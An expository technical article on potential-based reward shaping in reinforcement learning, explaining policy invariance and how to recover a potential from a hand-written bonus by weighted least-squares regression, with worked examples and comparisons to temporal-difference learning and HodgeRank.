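# Fitting a Potential Function to a Hand-Written Reward Bonus by Regression

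## Reward bonuses, potentials and unchanged optimal policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each step. In many tasks it is nearly always zero, as when a robot receives a reward for reaching a door but nothing on the way there. Designers therefore often add a hand-written bonus to the original reward, for example for every step that brings the robot nearer to the door. Researchers call this reward shaping. It can make learning much faster, but it can also change which behaviour collects the most reward, and the agent then learns to do something the designer did not intend.

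A reward bonus does not change which policies are optimal if it comes from a potential, a function that assigns a number to every state. The bonus for each step is then the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current state. Given a hand-written bonus, it makes sense to ask whether such a function exists and to look for it by regression on recorded steps.

### The decision process

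The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s (for a bicycle, its position, speed and tilt), chooses an action a, and moves to a next state s' with a probability that depends only on s and a. The triple (s, a, s') is called a transition. The base reward R(s, a, s') defines the task. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each later step's reward once more, so a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and onwards has the return

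R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The agent's next state is partly random, so policies are compared by their expected return, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher one. If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the return is finite even for a run that never ends. When γ = 1, the process must eventually end for the comparison to make sense.

A designer who adds a bonus F(s, a, s') trains the agent on R + F but still cares about R. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes this as training the agent on one process and evaluating it on another. Policy invariance makes this safe because it means that adding F does not change the set of optimal policies.

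### The bicycle that rode in circles

The standard example of a bonus encouraging unwanted behaviour comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm report, in a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that they at first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned the bonus on the part of each circle where it was heading for the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

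Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four states with a goal at the right-hand end and no discounting. Each step along the row gives a reward of −1, and the final step into the goal gives 100. A bonus of 3 for each rightward step along the row raises the reward for those steps to +2, while a step left still gives −1. Going right and then left therefore earns +1, and the agent can repeat this for as long as it likes. With enough repetitions, the total outweighs the 100 at the goal.

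We can fix the bonus by penalizing steps back. We give the four states the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, give the goal 9 as well, and define the bonus for each step as the potential at its end minus the potential at its start. A step right still adds 3 to the reward, but a step left now subtracts 3, so a right-left loop totals −2, the same as it did without a bonus.

### Potential-based bonuses

With discounting the formula needs a γ. A bonus is potential-based if there is one function Φ over states, bounded and equal to zero at terminal states, such that on every possible transition

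F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The action does not appear on the right-hand side. Neither does the route by which the agent reached s.

To see why such a bonus is harmless, add it up along a run of n steps, with the discounting that the return applies:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero because γⁿ does and Φ is bounded. If the run stops in a terminal state, Φ(sₙ) is zero. In both cases the total bonus is −Φ(s₀).

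For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and a run passes through states with potentials 2, 5 and 4 before ending in a terminal state. The three bonuses are 2.5, −1.4 and −4. Discounted, they add up to 2.5 − 1.26 − 3.24 = −2. An agent that jumps straight from the start to the terminal state gets the same total from a single bonus of −2.

Since the agent does not choose its start state, every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, so the entire ranking of policies stays the same. If the start state is random, that amount is minus the average of Φ over start states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) includes this result as a lemma. Similarly, the expected return from taking an action in state s and then following any fixed policy drops by Φ(s) for every action, so the differences between actions do not change. Klassen concludes that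 near-optimal policies remain near-optimal, which matters because trained agents are rarely better than near-optimal.

Because the bonuses telescope, a policy cannot raise its total by looping. Single transitions in a loop can still carry positive bonuses, so Bahrpeyma warns that it is too strong to say that loops earn no bonus.

A designer writing a bonus by hand can easily leave out the γ in the formula. Suppose the designer gives +1 for a step nearer to the goal, −1 for a step away and 0 for standing still. This bonus is a difference of distances, Φ(s') − Φ(s), and with γ = 0.9 it is not potential-based. An agent that paces forward and back forever receives a total bonus of 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …, or about 0.53, while an agent that stands still in the same place receives 0. Under a potential-based bonus, the two totals would have to be equal. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement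 Learning*, gives this undiscounted difference as an example of a bonus that preserves the optimal policies only if the designer tunes it to particular transition probabilities.

The guarantee covers optimal policies but not how quickly, or whether, an agent finds one. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a paper on navigation with a limited view, makes this distinction in its title. Bahrpeyma cites an experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential measurably improved the results of deep reinforcement learning, although the change should make no difference in theory.

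### Why no other form is safe everywhere

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that if F is potential-based, R + F and R have the same optimal policies. They also proved a converse, that if F is not potential-based, there are transition probabilities and a base reward for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates this converse in full.

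People often overlook the words "there exist" in the necessity result. A potential is necessary only for a guarantee that covers all dynamics and all base rewards. A bonus with no potential behind it does harm in some environment, but that need not be the designer's environment, and the bonus may well be harmless in a particular task. Ng and colleagues allow that further assumptions about the decision process can lift the requirement.

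A more specific worry about the 1999 converse is that it allows any transition probabilities, including ones that carry the agent from any state to any other in a single step. A designer working on a grid world may not know where the walls are, but does know that the agent can't jump between distant cells. Some bonuses may therefore fail only in worlds that could never occur.

In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) start from a transition graph, with states as points and possible transitions as arrows between them. They require the bonus to be harmless for every base reward, but only under transition probabilities that use no arrow outside the graph. Even under this weaker requirement, the bonus must be potential-based, provided that whenever arrows lead from s to two different states s' and s'', one action can lead to s' and a different action can lead to s''.

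Their proof is worth following because it builds the potential on the way. Suppose F is harmless for every base reward. Then it is harmless when the base reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal in that case, so every policy must also be optimal when F is the only reward there is. It follows that two actions leading from s to the same s' carry the same bonus; otherwise, in a world where both of them lead there for certain, the agent would do better with one than with the other. Now take two endless runs from the same state. Because actions can tell successors apart, there is a world without chance in which the agent can follow either run, and since neither may beat the other, their discounted bonuses add up to the same total. The total therefore depends on the start state alone. Let Φ(s) be minus that total. A run that begins with the transition (s, a, s') has the total F(s, a,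 s') plus γ times the total from s', so

−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s') − γΦ(s'),

and rearranging gives the potential-based form. If no single bonus exceeds C in size, Φ cannot exceed C/(1 − γ).

The proviso about actions matters. Suppose the agent never revisits its start state, which has a single action, after which chance picks one of two successors. A bonus for one of the two outcomes raises every policy's expected return by the same amount, because no policy can influence the draw. The bonus therefore leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but no potential produces it if all other bonuses are zero and the runs go on forever.

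### Bounded potentials, and zero at the end

The telescoping argument leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) behind, and two conditions in the definition exist to get rid of it.

With finitely many states every potential is bounded, so the boundedness condition matters only in infinite state spaces. Jenner and colleagues give an example on the integers, where the agent starts at 0 and moves outwards forever in either the positive or the negative direction. Any bonus on this graph is a discounted difference of some Φ, because no two routes meet and so they can't require different values of Φ at the same state. Suppose the bonus is 1 for each positive step and 0 for each negative step. Its discounted total is 1/(1 − γ) if the agent moves in the positive direction and 0 otherwise, so it favours the positive direction. A Φ that reproduces this bonus grows roughly as fast as γⁿ shrinks, so the leftover term does not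 go to zero.

Terminal states cause more trouble in practice. Grześ constructs a case in which one action leads to a terminal state with base reward 0 and potential 1000, and another leads to a terminal state with base reward 100 and potential 10. The state where the agent chooses has potential 0. After shaping, the two actions yield 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the wrong one for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting Φ to zero at the state where the run stops solves this. Setting the bonus on the last transition to zero does not, since the same gap in potential can occur one step earlier. Grześ also applies the solution to runs that hit a time limit. The state where such a run stops needs a potential of zero on that run, even if it keeps its ordinary potential on runs that pass through it.

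Without discounting, the potential at the terminal states can be any constant. The potential of 9 at the goal in the bicycle example did no harm because subtracting 9 from all five potentials gives zero at the goal and changes no bonus. With γ below 1, the choice of constant matters, because a positive one adds more to the return of an agent that reaches the end sooner.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies directly on the condition, using guidance from a vision language model to supply the potential. Even if the potential is wrong about which states are good, the ordering of policies stays the same as long as terminal states have potential zero.

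### From a written bonus back to its potential

Shaping theory usually starts with a potential Φ and computes the bonus F from it. But designers often start by writing a bonus that seems sensible, with a few terms for progress, smoothness and staying in lane, and no potential in mind. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving and found near-universal flaws.

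Recovering Φ from such a bonus is first of all a way to test, without training an agent, whether the bonus can change the optimal policies. If a suitable Φ reproduces F on every possible transition, the bonus cannot change them.

A recovered Φ also shows which states the bonus marks as valuable. Klassen writes that the ideal potential is close to the optimal value function, which gives the best expected return available from each state, and that with an exact match the shaped problem has optimal value zero everywhere. Bahrpeyma describes a related 2003 result by Wiewiora. If an agent keeps a table of action values and picks actions by comparing them, a potential-based bonus has the same effect as starting the table at Φ. The recovered potential can therefore be read as the designer's unstated guess about how good each state is, and a high value on a state just short of a cliff may reveal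 a mistake in that guess.

A bonus that is almost potential-based can be repaired by replacing it with its potential-based part, much as the penalty for leftward steps repaired the bicycle example. The replacement is guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged if it meets the two conditions on Φ.

No published paper appears to present this recovery by regression as a named test, but all its parts have been published in work on shaping theory, discrete calculus on decision processes, least-squares ranking and methods for comparing reward functions. The central part is another theorem of Jenner and colleagues. On a finite transition graph with a weight on each transition, every bonus splits uniquely into a discounted difference of some potential and a remainder orthogonal to all such differences. A least-squares fit computes that split.

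## Setting up and solving the least-squares problem

For each transition, the requirement F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is a linear equation in the unknown potentials. A log with a thousand different transitions among a hundred states gives a thousand equations in a hundred unknowns. Usually no Φ satisfies them all, so least squares finds the Φ that minimizes the sum of squared errors.

### One row per transition

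Suppose the log contains n transitions among m non-terminal states. Let φ be the column of m unknown potentials and f the column of n bonuses. The design matrix M has one row per transition and one column per state. In the row for a transition from s to s', the entry in the column of s is −1, the entry in the column of s' is γ, and all others are zero. If s and s' are the same state, the two entries add to γ − 1. A terminal state has potential zero and needs no column, so the row for a run's last transition has −1 as its only nonzero entry.

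Row i of Mφ is γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for the i-th transition. A potential reproduces the bonus on all the recorded transitions if and only if Mφ = f has a solution. When there is none, the fitted potential minimises the weighted squared error

J(Φ) = Σᵢ wᵢ [Fᵢ − γΦ(s'ᵢ) + Φ(sᵢ)]²,

where wᵢ is a positive weight for transition i. Setting the derivative with respect to each potential to zero gives the normal equations

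MᵀWM φ = MᵀW f,

in which W is the diagonal matrix of weights and Mᵀ is M with rows and columns exchanged. There is one equation per state, and it has a simple meaning in terms of the residuals r = f − Mφ:

(sum of w·r over transitions out of s) = γ × (sum of w·r over transitions into s).

A self-loop counts on both sides. If the left side were larger, lowering Φ(s) slightly would reduce the total error, so the fit would not be the best possible.

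The undiscounted version of this regression comes from ranking. In *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) rank items such as films when each viewer has rated only a few of them. For every pair of films, they average the difference in score over the viewers who rated both. They then fit one score per film so that the differences between scores come as close as possible to those averages, with more weight on pairs that more viewers rated. The residual consists of cycles, as when viewers on average prefer the first film to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, and the paper uses the size of the residual as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.

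In the ranking problem, the comparison of film 2 with film 1 is always the negative of the comparison of film 1 with film 2, so one direction is enough. With discounting (γ below 1), the two directions of a transition carry different information. The fitted bonuses for a step from s to s' and the step back add up to −(1 − γ)[Φ(s) + Φ(s')], so together they depend on the level of the potentials as well as on their difference.

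### The procedure

1. Collect transitions (s, a, s') from any policy, or list all the possible ones if the task is small. Mark the terminal states. If the training code treats a time limit as the end of the run, record the last transition of such a run as leading to a terminal state, since Grześ showed that the potential has to be zero there too.

2. Evaluate F on each transition by running the bonus code on its own. Training logs often hold only the sum R + F, and a potential fitted to the sum says nothing about the bonus. If the base reward itself were potential-based, every policy would be optimal and there would be nothing to learn, so R leaves a residual in any task worth training on. Use the same γ in M as in training.

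3. Merge repeated copies of the same (s, a, s') into one row and add up their weights. Do not merge different actions that lead from s to the same s'. Their rows in M are identical, but their bonuses may differ. If one action earns +1 and the other −1, the average is 0, which Φ = 0 fits perfectly, while an agent trained on the bonus would choose the first action every time.

4. Choose the weights. With counts as weights, common transitions dominate the fit. With equal weights, a transition that occurred once matters as much as one that occurred ten thousand times. The choice makes no difference to the residual if some Φ fits every row exactly. All weights must be positive; Jenner and colleagues remove a transition from the graph if they want to exclude it.

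5. Fix the potentials of terminal states at zero by leaving out their columns. A constant bonus of 1 per step shows what happens otherwise. At γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state, terminal ones included, reproduces this bonus everywhere, although it rewards the agent for dragging out the run. With the terminal potential at zero, ending the run from s requires Φ(s) = −1 and waiting in s requires Φ(s) = −10, so the conflict shows up in the residual.

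6. Solve for φ. No row has more than two non-zero entries, so a sparse least-squares routine can handle long logs. It is better to multiply each row of M and f by √w and pass them to the routine than to compute MᵀWM, which magnifies rounding errors when γ is close to 1. Several potentials may fit equally well, depending on coverage, but they all have the same fitted part and the same residual.

7. Report the residual share, the fitted potential and the residuals transition by transition, with the largest first. State γ and the weights as well, because the numbers depend on both.

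### An example with two states

Take two states, A and B, and γ = 0.9. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other. To encourage moving from A to B, the designer gives that transition a bonus of 1 and the other three a bonus of 0. All four transitions have weight 1.

| Transition | Entry for Φ(A) | Entry for Φ(B) | Bonus | Fitted part | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | −1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.749 | 0.251 |
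| B→A | 0.9 | −1 | 0 | −0.249 | 0.249 |
| A→A | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.276 | −0.276 |
| B→B | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.224 | −0.224 |

Multiplying out the second and third columns gives the normal equations

1.82 Φ(A) − 1.8 Φ(B) = −1
−1.8 Φ(A) + 1.82 Φ(B) = 0.9.

Adding the two equations gives 0.02 [Φ(A) + Φ(B)] = −0.1, so the potentials sum to −5. Subtracting the second from the first gives 3.62 [Φ(A) − Φ(B)] = −1.9, so Φ(A) − Φ(B) ≈ −0.525. Therefore Φ(A) ≈ −2.76 and Φ(B) ≈ −2.24, and these values give the last two columns of the table. The squared residuals sum to 0.251 and the squared bonuses to 1, so the residual share is about 0.25.

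No potential could have reproduced the bonus exactly. A bonus of 0 for staying in A requires −0.1 Φ(A) = 0, so Φ(A) must be zero. Φ(B) must be zero for the same reason, and then the bonus for A→B would also have to be zero.

The fitted part is the potential-based bonus closest to the one the designer wrote. It gives 0.749 for moving to B, −0.249 for moving back, and a small positive bonus for waiting. An agent that starts in A and stays there forever receives a discounted total of 0.276/(1 − 0.9), or 2.76. An agent that moves back and forth forever receives the same total, because the discounted bonuses telescope. Under the original bonus, the first agent gets nothing, and the second gets a new bonus on every round trip.

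Now suppose the designer starts from the potentials Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1 and computes the bonus from them, which gives 0.9 for A→B, −1 for B→A, 0 for A→A and −0.1 for B→B. The right-hand sides of the normal equations become −1.8 and 1.82, and the solution is again Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1, with no residual. A designer working by hand would probably forget the penalty of 0.1 for waiting in B. Without it, the bonus is no longer potential-based, but the residual share is only about 0.004.

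In the two normal equations, the difference Φ(A) − Φ(B) has a factor of 3.62 and the sum Φ(A) + Φ(B) has a factor of 0.02, so the data determine the difference much better than the sum. They constrain the common level of the potentials only weakly because raising both by 1 lowers each fitted bonus by only 0.1. At γ = 0.99 the factor on the sum falls to 0.0002, which is why rounding errors become a problem in step 6.

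### Gradient, divergence and the smallest remainder

Jenner and colleagues arrive at the same equations through a discounted version of vector calculus on the transition graph. They call γΦ(s') − Φ(s) the gradient of Φ. It turns a function on states into a function on transitions, and M is its matrix. The divergence goes the other way, from transitions to states:

(div F)(s) = [ (sum of w·F over transitions out of s) − γ × (sum of w·F over transitions into s) ] / ν(s),

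where ν(s) is a positive weight for the state. They describe it as the outgoing flow of reward minus the discounted incoming flow. The γ in this formula is not an arbitrary choice. In ordinary calculus, integration by parts links gradient and divergence, and Jenner and colleagues define their divergence as the one operator that satisfies the analogous rule on the graph,

Σ w · F · grad Φ = − Σ ν · div F · Φ,

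with the first sum over transitions and the second over states.

Applying the gradient and then the divergence gives the Laplacian, Δ. In matrix form the divergence is −N⁻¹MᵀW and the Laplacian is −N⁻¹MᵀWM, where N is the diagonal matrix of state weights. Multiplying both sides of the normal equations by −N⁻¹ turns them into

ΔΦ = div F, or Φ = Δ⁻¹ div F

when Δ has an inverse. The state weights appear on both sides and cancel, so only the transition weights affect the fit. In the two-state example, with all weights equal to 1, the divergence of the bonus is 1 at A and −0.9 at B. Anyone comparing formulas should note that Jiang and colleagues define their Laplacian with the opposite sign, so their normal equations have a minus sign in front of the divergence.

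The balance condition on the residuals now means that the residual has zero divergence. By the integration-by-parts rule, a reward with zero divergence is orthogonal to every gradient, so the weighted sum of their products over all transitions is zero. This is the orthogonal split mentioned earlier, with the fitted part as the gradient and the residual as the remainder. Jenner and colleagues extend the formalism to infinite state spaces, where the split needs further conditions.

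Because the two parts are orthogonal, their sums of squares add up to that of the bonus, so the residual share of a least-squares fit always lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the fitted part contributes 0.749 and the residual 0.251, for a total of 1.

Jenner and colleagues also prove that, of all the rewards potential shaping can produce from the original one, the remainder has the smallest weighted sum of squares. If the transitions cover the task and the potential is zero at terminal states, the difference between F and its residual is potential-based, so R plus the residual has the same optimal policies as R + F. The residual is therefore the smallest bonus that has the same effect on the ranking of policies as the designer's.

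The residual is also stable. If two bonuses differ by some amount in this norm (the square root of the weighted sum of squares), their residuals differ by at most that amount. Small errors in evaluating F therefore cannot change the residual much, but they can be amplified in the potential, by a factor of up to 7 in the two-state example.

Least squares tends to spread a discrepancy across transitions. In the two-state example, the designer's bonus was on one transition, but the residual has four entries of roughly equal size. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) describes a related method that makes learned rewards easier to read by replacing them with equivalent ones that are as sparse or as smooth as possible. It can recover a sparse reward from under complicated shaping. Jiang and colleagues discuss minimising absolute errors instead of squared ones, which makes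 the fit less sensitive to outliers. In our example, the smallest possible sum of absolute residuals is 1, which Φ = 0 achieves. The original bonus is therefore already one of the best answers, and its single non-zero entry shows which transition the designer had in mind. But other potentials also reach a sum of 1, with quite different residuals, whereas least squares gives a unique residual that a single linear solve can find.

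### The potential as a value function

Rearranging the potential-based formula gives

Φ(s) = −F(s, a, s') + γΦ(s').

This has the form of a Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. The reward here is −F, so a potential is a value function for the negated bonus.

The bonus built from the potentials 0 and 1 illustrates this. With the signs reversed, waiting in B earns 0.1 per step, or 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 if the agent waits forever. Moving from B to A and staying there also earns 1, all of it on the first step. From A, the agent can stay and earn 0, or it can lose 0.9 by moving to B and then earn 0.9 × 1 from there, for a total of 0. Every policy has value 0 from A and 1 from B, which are the potentials.

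With the hand-written bonus, the value of A depends on the policy. Staying in A gives a total bonus of 0, while moving back and forth from A gives −1 on every second step, for a discounted total of −1/(1 − 0.81), or about −5.26. The fitted potential of −2.76 lies between the two. An ordinary value function averages over one policy's actions and over chance, whereas the regression fits the potential to all the recorded transitions, whichever policy chose them. Where the policies give a state different values, the fitted potential is a compromise, and the mismatch remains in the residual.

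### Why the error is squared for each transition

Software for learning value functions could therefore fit Φ if given −F as the reward. Researchers have good reasons to avoid the objective J when learning value functions, but those reasons do not apply to fitting a potential.

A value function has to satisfy its Bellman equation only on average over next states. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) distinguishes the Bellman error, the gap in the averaged equation, from the temporal-difference error, the gap for a single sampled next state. A log directly provides only temporal-difference errors. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves for one kind of value function that the expected squared temporal-difference error equals the squared Bellman error plus γ² times the variance of the next state's value. More data does not remove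 this extra term. Minimising the squared temporal-difference error therefore favours values that vary little between the possible next states, even when the true values vary a lot.

The standard remedy is double sampling, which uses two independent next states for the same state and action. A log of real experience rarely contains such pairs. According to *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022), this has made it difficult to design practical algorithms that minimise the squared Bellman error, and *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) still describes it as a severe limitation. *Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the problem disappears in deterministic environments, because there is no average over next states to take.

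The equation for a potential contains no average even in a random environment. It has to hold for every possible next state separately. For a fixed state and action, the expected squared error is

E[(F − γΦ(s') + Φ(s))²] = (E[F − γΦ(s')] + Φ(s))² + Var[F − γΦ(s')].

In Kang's setting the reward depends only on the state and action, so the variance comes from the next state's value and remains even when the values are right. A bonus F(s, a, s') can also vary with the next state. If it is potential-based and Φ is the right potential, F − γΦ(s') equals −Φ(s) for every s', so the variance is zero. If no Φ makes the variance zero, the bonus varies with the next state in a way that no potential can match. The regression should detect this, so the variance term belongs in the objective, and one next state per row is enough.

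Averaging over next states can be justified if the designer cares about only one set of transition probabilities. Kang restates a theorem from econometrics and inverse reinforcement learning about agents that also receive a reward for acting randomly. With fixed transition probabilities, two rewards that depend on state and action lead such an agent to the same policy if and only if they differ by a potential-based term averaged over next states. The averaged and per-transition tests disagree about the earlier bonus for one outcome of a chance draw. Suppose the start state S leads to X or Y with equal probability, and the agent then stays forever in the state it reaches. A bonus of 1 for arriving in X passes the averaged test, with Φ(S) = −0.5 and Φ(X) = Φ(Y) = 0, but fails the per-transition test. The averaged test does not cover an environment in which the agent can choose between X and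 Y, and it again requires double sampling or a reliable estimate of the transition probabilities.

### Why temporal-difference updates give a different answer

Most value learners do not minimise J at all. On each transition, temporal-difference learning with reward −F makes the update

Φ(s) ← Φ(s) + α[−F(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)],

where α is a small step size. The update moves Φ(s) towards the target −F + γΦ(s') and treats the target as fixed, although it also contains Φ. Following the gradient of the squared error would move Φ(s') as well. For this reason researchers call the rule a semi-gradient update. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* identifies it as the mechanism behind the whole temporal-difference family, including the deep Q-network (DQN). In code the difference can be a single instruction that stops gradients from flowing through the target, which Murphy (2025), in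 *Reinforcement Learning*, calls a detached target. Someone who adapts an existing value learner to fit a potential has to remove that instruction.

When the potential has one free number per state, temporal-difference learning reaches its fixed point when the weighted residuals on the transitions out of each state sum to zero. The least-squares condition also includes the residuals on the transitions into each state. Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point or minimize the Bellman Residual?*, gives matrix formulas for both solutions. In the notation used here, both satisfy XᵀWMφ = XᵀWf. For least squares, X = M, while for temporal-difference learning, X keeps the −1 in each row of M and drops the γ.

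For the hand-written bonus on A and B, temporal-difference learning gives −2.75 and −2.25, the values of −F for an agent that moves or stays with equal probability. The sum of squared residuals is 0.2525, compared with 0.2514 for least squares, so the choice of method makes hardly any difference here.

It matters much more for the bonus on arriving in X. With equal weight on the transitions S→X, S→Y, X→X and Y→Y, and γ still at 0.9, temporal-difference learning sets Φ(S) to −0.5 and sets Φ(X) and Φ(Y) to zero, because the agent gets no further bonus after it arrives. This leaves residuals of 0.5 and −0.5 on the first two transitions, and their squares add up to half of the squared bonus. Least squares keeps Φ(S) at −0.5 but moves Φ(X) to 0.55 and Φ(Y) to −0.55. The first two residuals almost vanish, the two self-loops have residuals of about 0.055 and −0.055, and the residual share drops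 to 0.006.

The least-squares solution is bad for learning values because it distorts the values of X and Y, which are truly zero, to reduce an error one step earlier. Scherrer warns that the same trade-off can have dramatic consequences, since an agent makes decisions based on the values of future states. A designer looking for a potential, however, has no reason to favor the equations for later states over those for earlier ones. Every transition constrains the same Φ equally, and only the least-squares solution shows how close any potential can come to the bonus. Even a result as low as 0.006 does not make this bonus potential-based, because an error of 0.055 on a self-loop recurs at every step and has a discounted sum of 0.55.

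Scherrer also proves that both methods find the exact solution when the chosen class of functions contains it. Both therefore fit the same potential to a potential-based bonus, as long as the temporal-difference computation succeeds, which it does not always do. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) notes that temporal-difference learning does not follow the gradient of any known objective. Murphy describes Baird's classic counterexample, which has seven states, rewards that are all zero and values that are a weighted sum of features. The correct values are zero and the features can represent them, yet the weights grow without limit when the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. As a shaping problem, this is a bonus of zero with the potential Φ = 0, which least squares would find immediately.

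A smaller example from Scherrer shows the same weakness. The only transitions are A→B and B→B, with equal weight, and the potential has one free parameter because Φ(B) must equal 2Φ(A). At γ = 5/6, the equation for the temporal-difference solution has no unique solution. At γ = 0.9, with a bonus of 1 on A→B and 0 on B→B, the temporal-difference solution is Φ(A) = 2.5 and Φ(B) = 5. Its squared residuals sum to 1.25, compared with 1 for Φ = 0. Least squares gives Φ(A) ≈ 1.18 and Φ(B) ≈ 2.35, with a residual share of 0.06.

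Without the restriction, the potentials −1 and 0 would reproduce this bonus exactly. The least-squares potentials are far from these values. The allowed potentials closest to −1 and 0 are −0.2 and −0.4, but their squared residuals sum to 1.35. A potential can therefore nearly reproduce the bonus while assigning the wrong values to the states.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, found the same mismatch in value learning, both in small examples and on standard benchmarks. Errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation can cancel, so the Bellman error is only weakly related to the distance from the true values. With finite data, infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the equation exactly. They argue against using the Bellman error as an objective because they want accurate values. The cancellation does no harm to someone who only wants to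 know whether a bonus is potential-based, since that requires only an accurate fitted bonus. But it matters to a designer who reads Φ as a guess about how good each state is. At γ = 0.99, for example, raising every potential by 10 changes each fitted bonus by only 0.1.

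## The residual as a measure of non-potential structure

The least-squares fit leaves a residual rᵢ on each transition. Dividing its weighted sum of squares by that of the bonus gives a number that does not depend on the size of the bonus:

residual share = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ² / Σᵢ wᵢFᵢ².

A share of 0 means that some potential reproduces the bonus on every recorded transition. A share of 1 means that no potential fits the bonus better than Φ = 0. This happens, for example, when the log contains only two equally weighted transitions from s to the same s', with bonuses of +1 and −1 for different actions.

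Regression software usually reports R², which compares the residuals with the variation of the data around their mean. Subtracting the mean would be a mistake here because even a constant bonus can affect the agent's behavior. In a task that can end, a bonus of 1 on every step rewards the agent for prolonging the run.

However, keeping the mean allows a constant added to every bonus to shrink the share. Suppose the designer of the two-state example adds 10 to all four bonuses. The task never ends, so every policy gains the same amount, and the residuals don't change. Their squares still sum to 0.251, but the squared bonuses now sum to 11² + 3 × 10² = 421, so the share drops from 0.25 to 0.0006. Adding any potential-based term has this effect, because it changes the denominator but not the numerator. A small share can therefore mean that the bonus contains a large harmless part, so it helps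 to read the residuals in units of reward as well. In the example, their root mean square is about 0.25 per transition both before and after the change.

### Structure and noise

In most regressions, some of the residual is noise. But a hand-written bonus is usually deterministic, giving the same number every time for the same transition. When it is, any residual above rounding error comes from a real conflict between bonuses.

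Human judgements vary by chance, so interpreting their residual requires a simulation that a deterministic bonus does not need. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, fitted one score per language model to votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. After Xing dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models remained, and the residual share was 4.2%. Xing then simulated the votes 2,000 times, assuming that the scores explain everything except chance variation in the vote counts. The average residual share in these simulations was 2.5%. Fewer than 1 in 100 simulations reached 4.2%, so the conflict between the votes and the scores is probably real, but chance alone could produce more than half of it.

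The exception is a bonus that depends on variables missing from the recorded state. For example, a penalty of 1 for changing the steering direction depends on the previous action, so the same (s, a, s') receives a bonus of −1 on some steps and 0 on others. If both are equally common, the best fit any potential can give is −0.5, which leaves half of the squared bonus on those steps unexplained. This problem is easy to detect before fitting because copies of the same transition have different bonuses. Adding the missing variable to the state fixes it.

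*Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* (Zhang, Tang and Lan, 2026) uses a similar residual to detect missing variables. It splits temporal-difference errors, rather than a bonus, into a potential part and a remainder. In one test, Zhang, Tang and Lan arranged ten states in a ring and built the rewards from a known potential, and the residual fell to numerical zero. When they added 0.1 to the reward on one transition, the residual settled at a positive value. They note that random transitions also add noise to the residual.

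The formula u(s') − γu(s) for the potential part puts the discount on the current state, so it cannot replace γΦ(s') − Φ(s) in a test for policy invariance. Suppose γ = 0.9, u(A) = 0 and u(B) = 1. An agent that starts in B and waits there receives a bonus of 0.1 per step, for a discounted total of 1, while one that moves to A and waits there receives a total of −0.9. This bonus has no residual under the formula, but it still favours waiting in B over moving to A.

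### Cycles in rankings

The ranking method of Jiang and colleagues, now known as HodgeRank, is the undiscounted precedent for the residual share. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes its weighted least-squares formula among methods for ranking language models. Jiang and colleagues divide the cycles in the residual into local cycles, which occur in triangles of three items, and global cycles, which run around longer loops with no conflict in any triangle. Global cycles can exist only where comparisons are missing, because if every pair has been compared, triangles fill every loop.

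The distinction affects which parts of a ranking are trustworthy. If the cycles are mostly local, the order of items with similar ranks is unreliable, but the order of items far apart in rank is still informative. Jiang and colleagues give the example of diners who cannot agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

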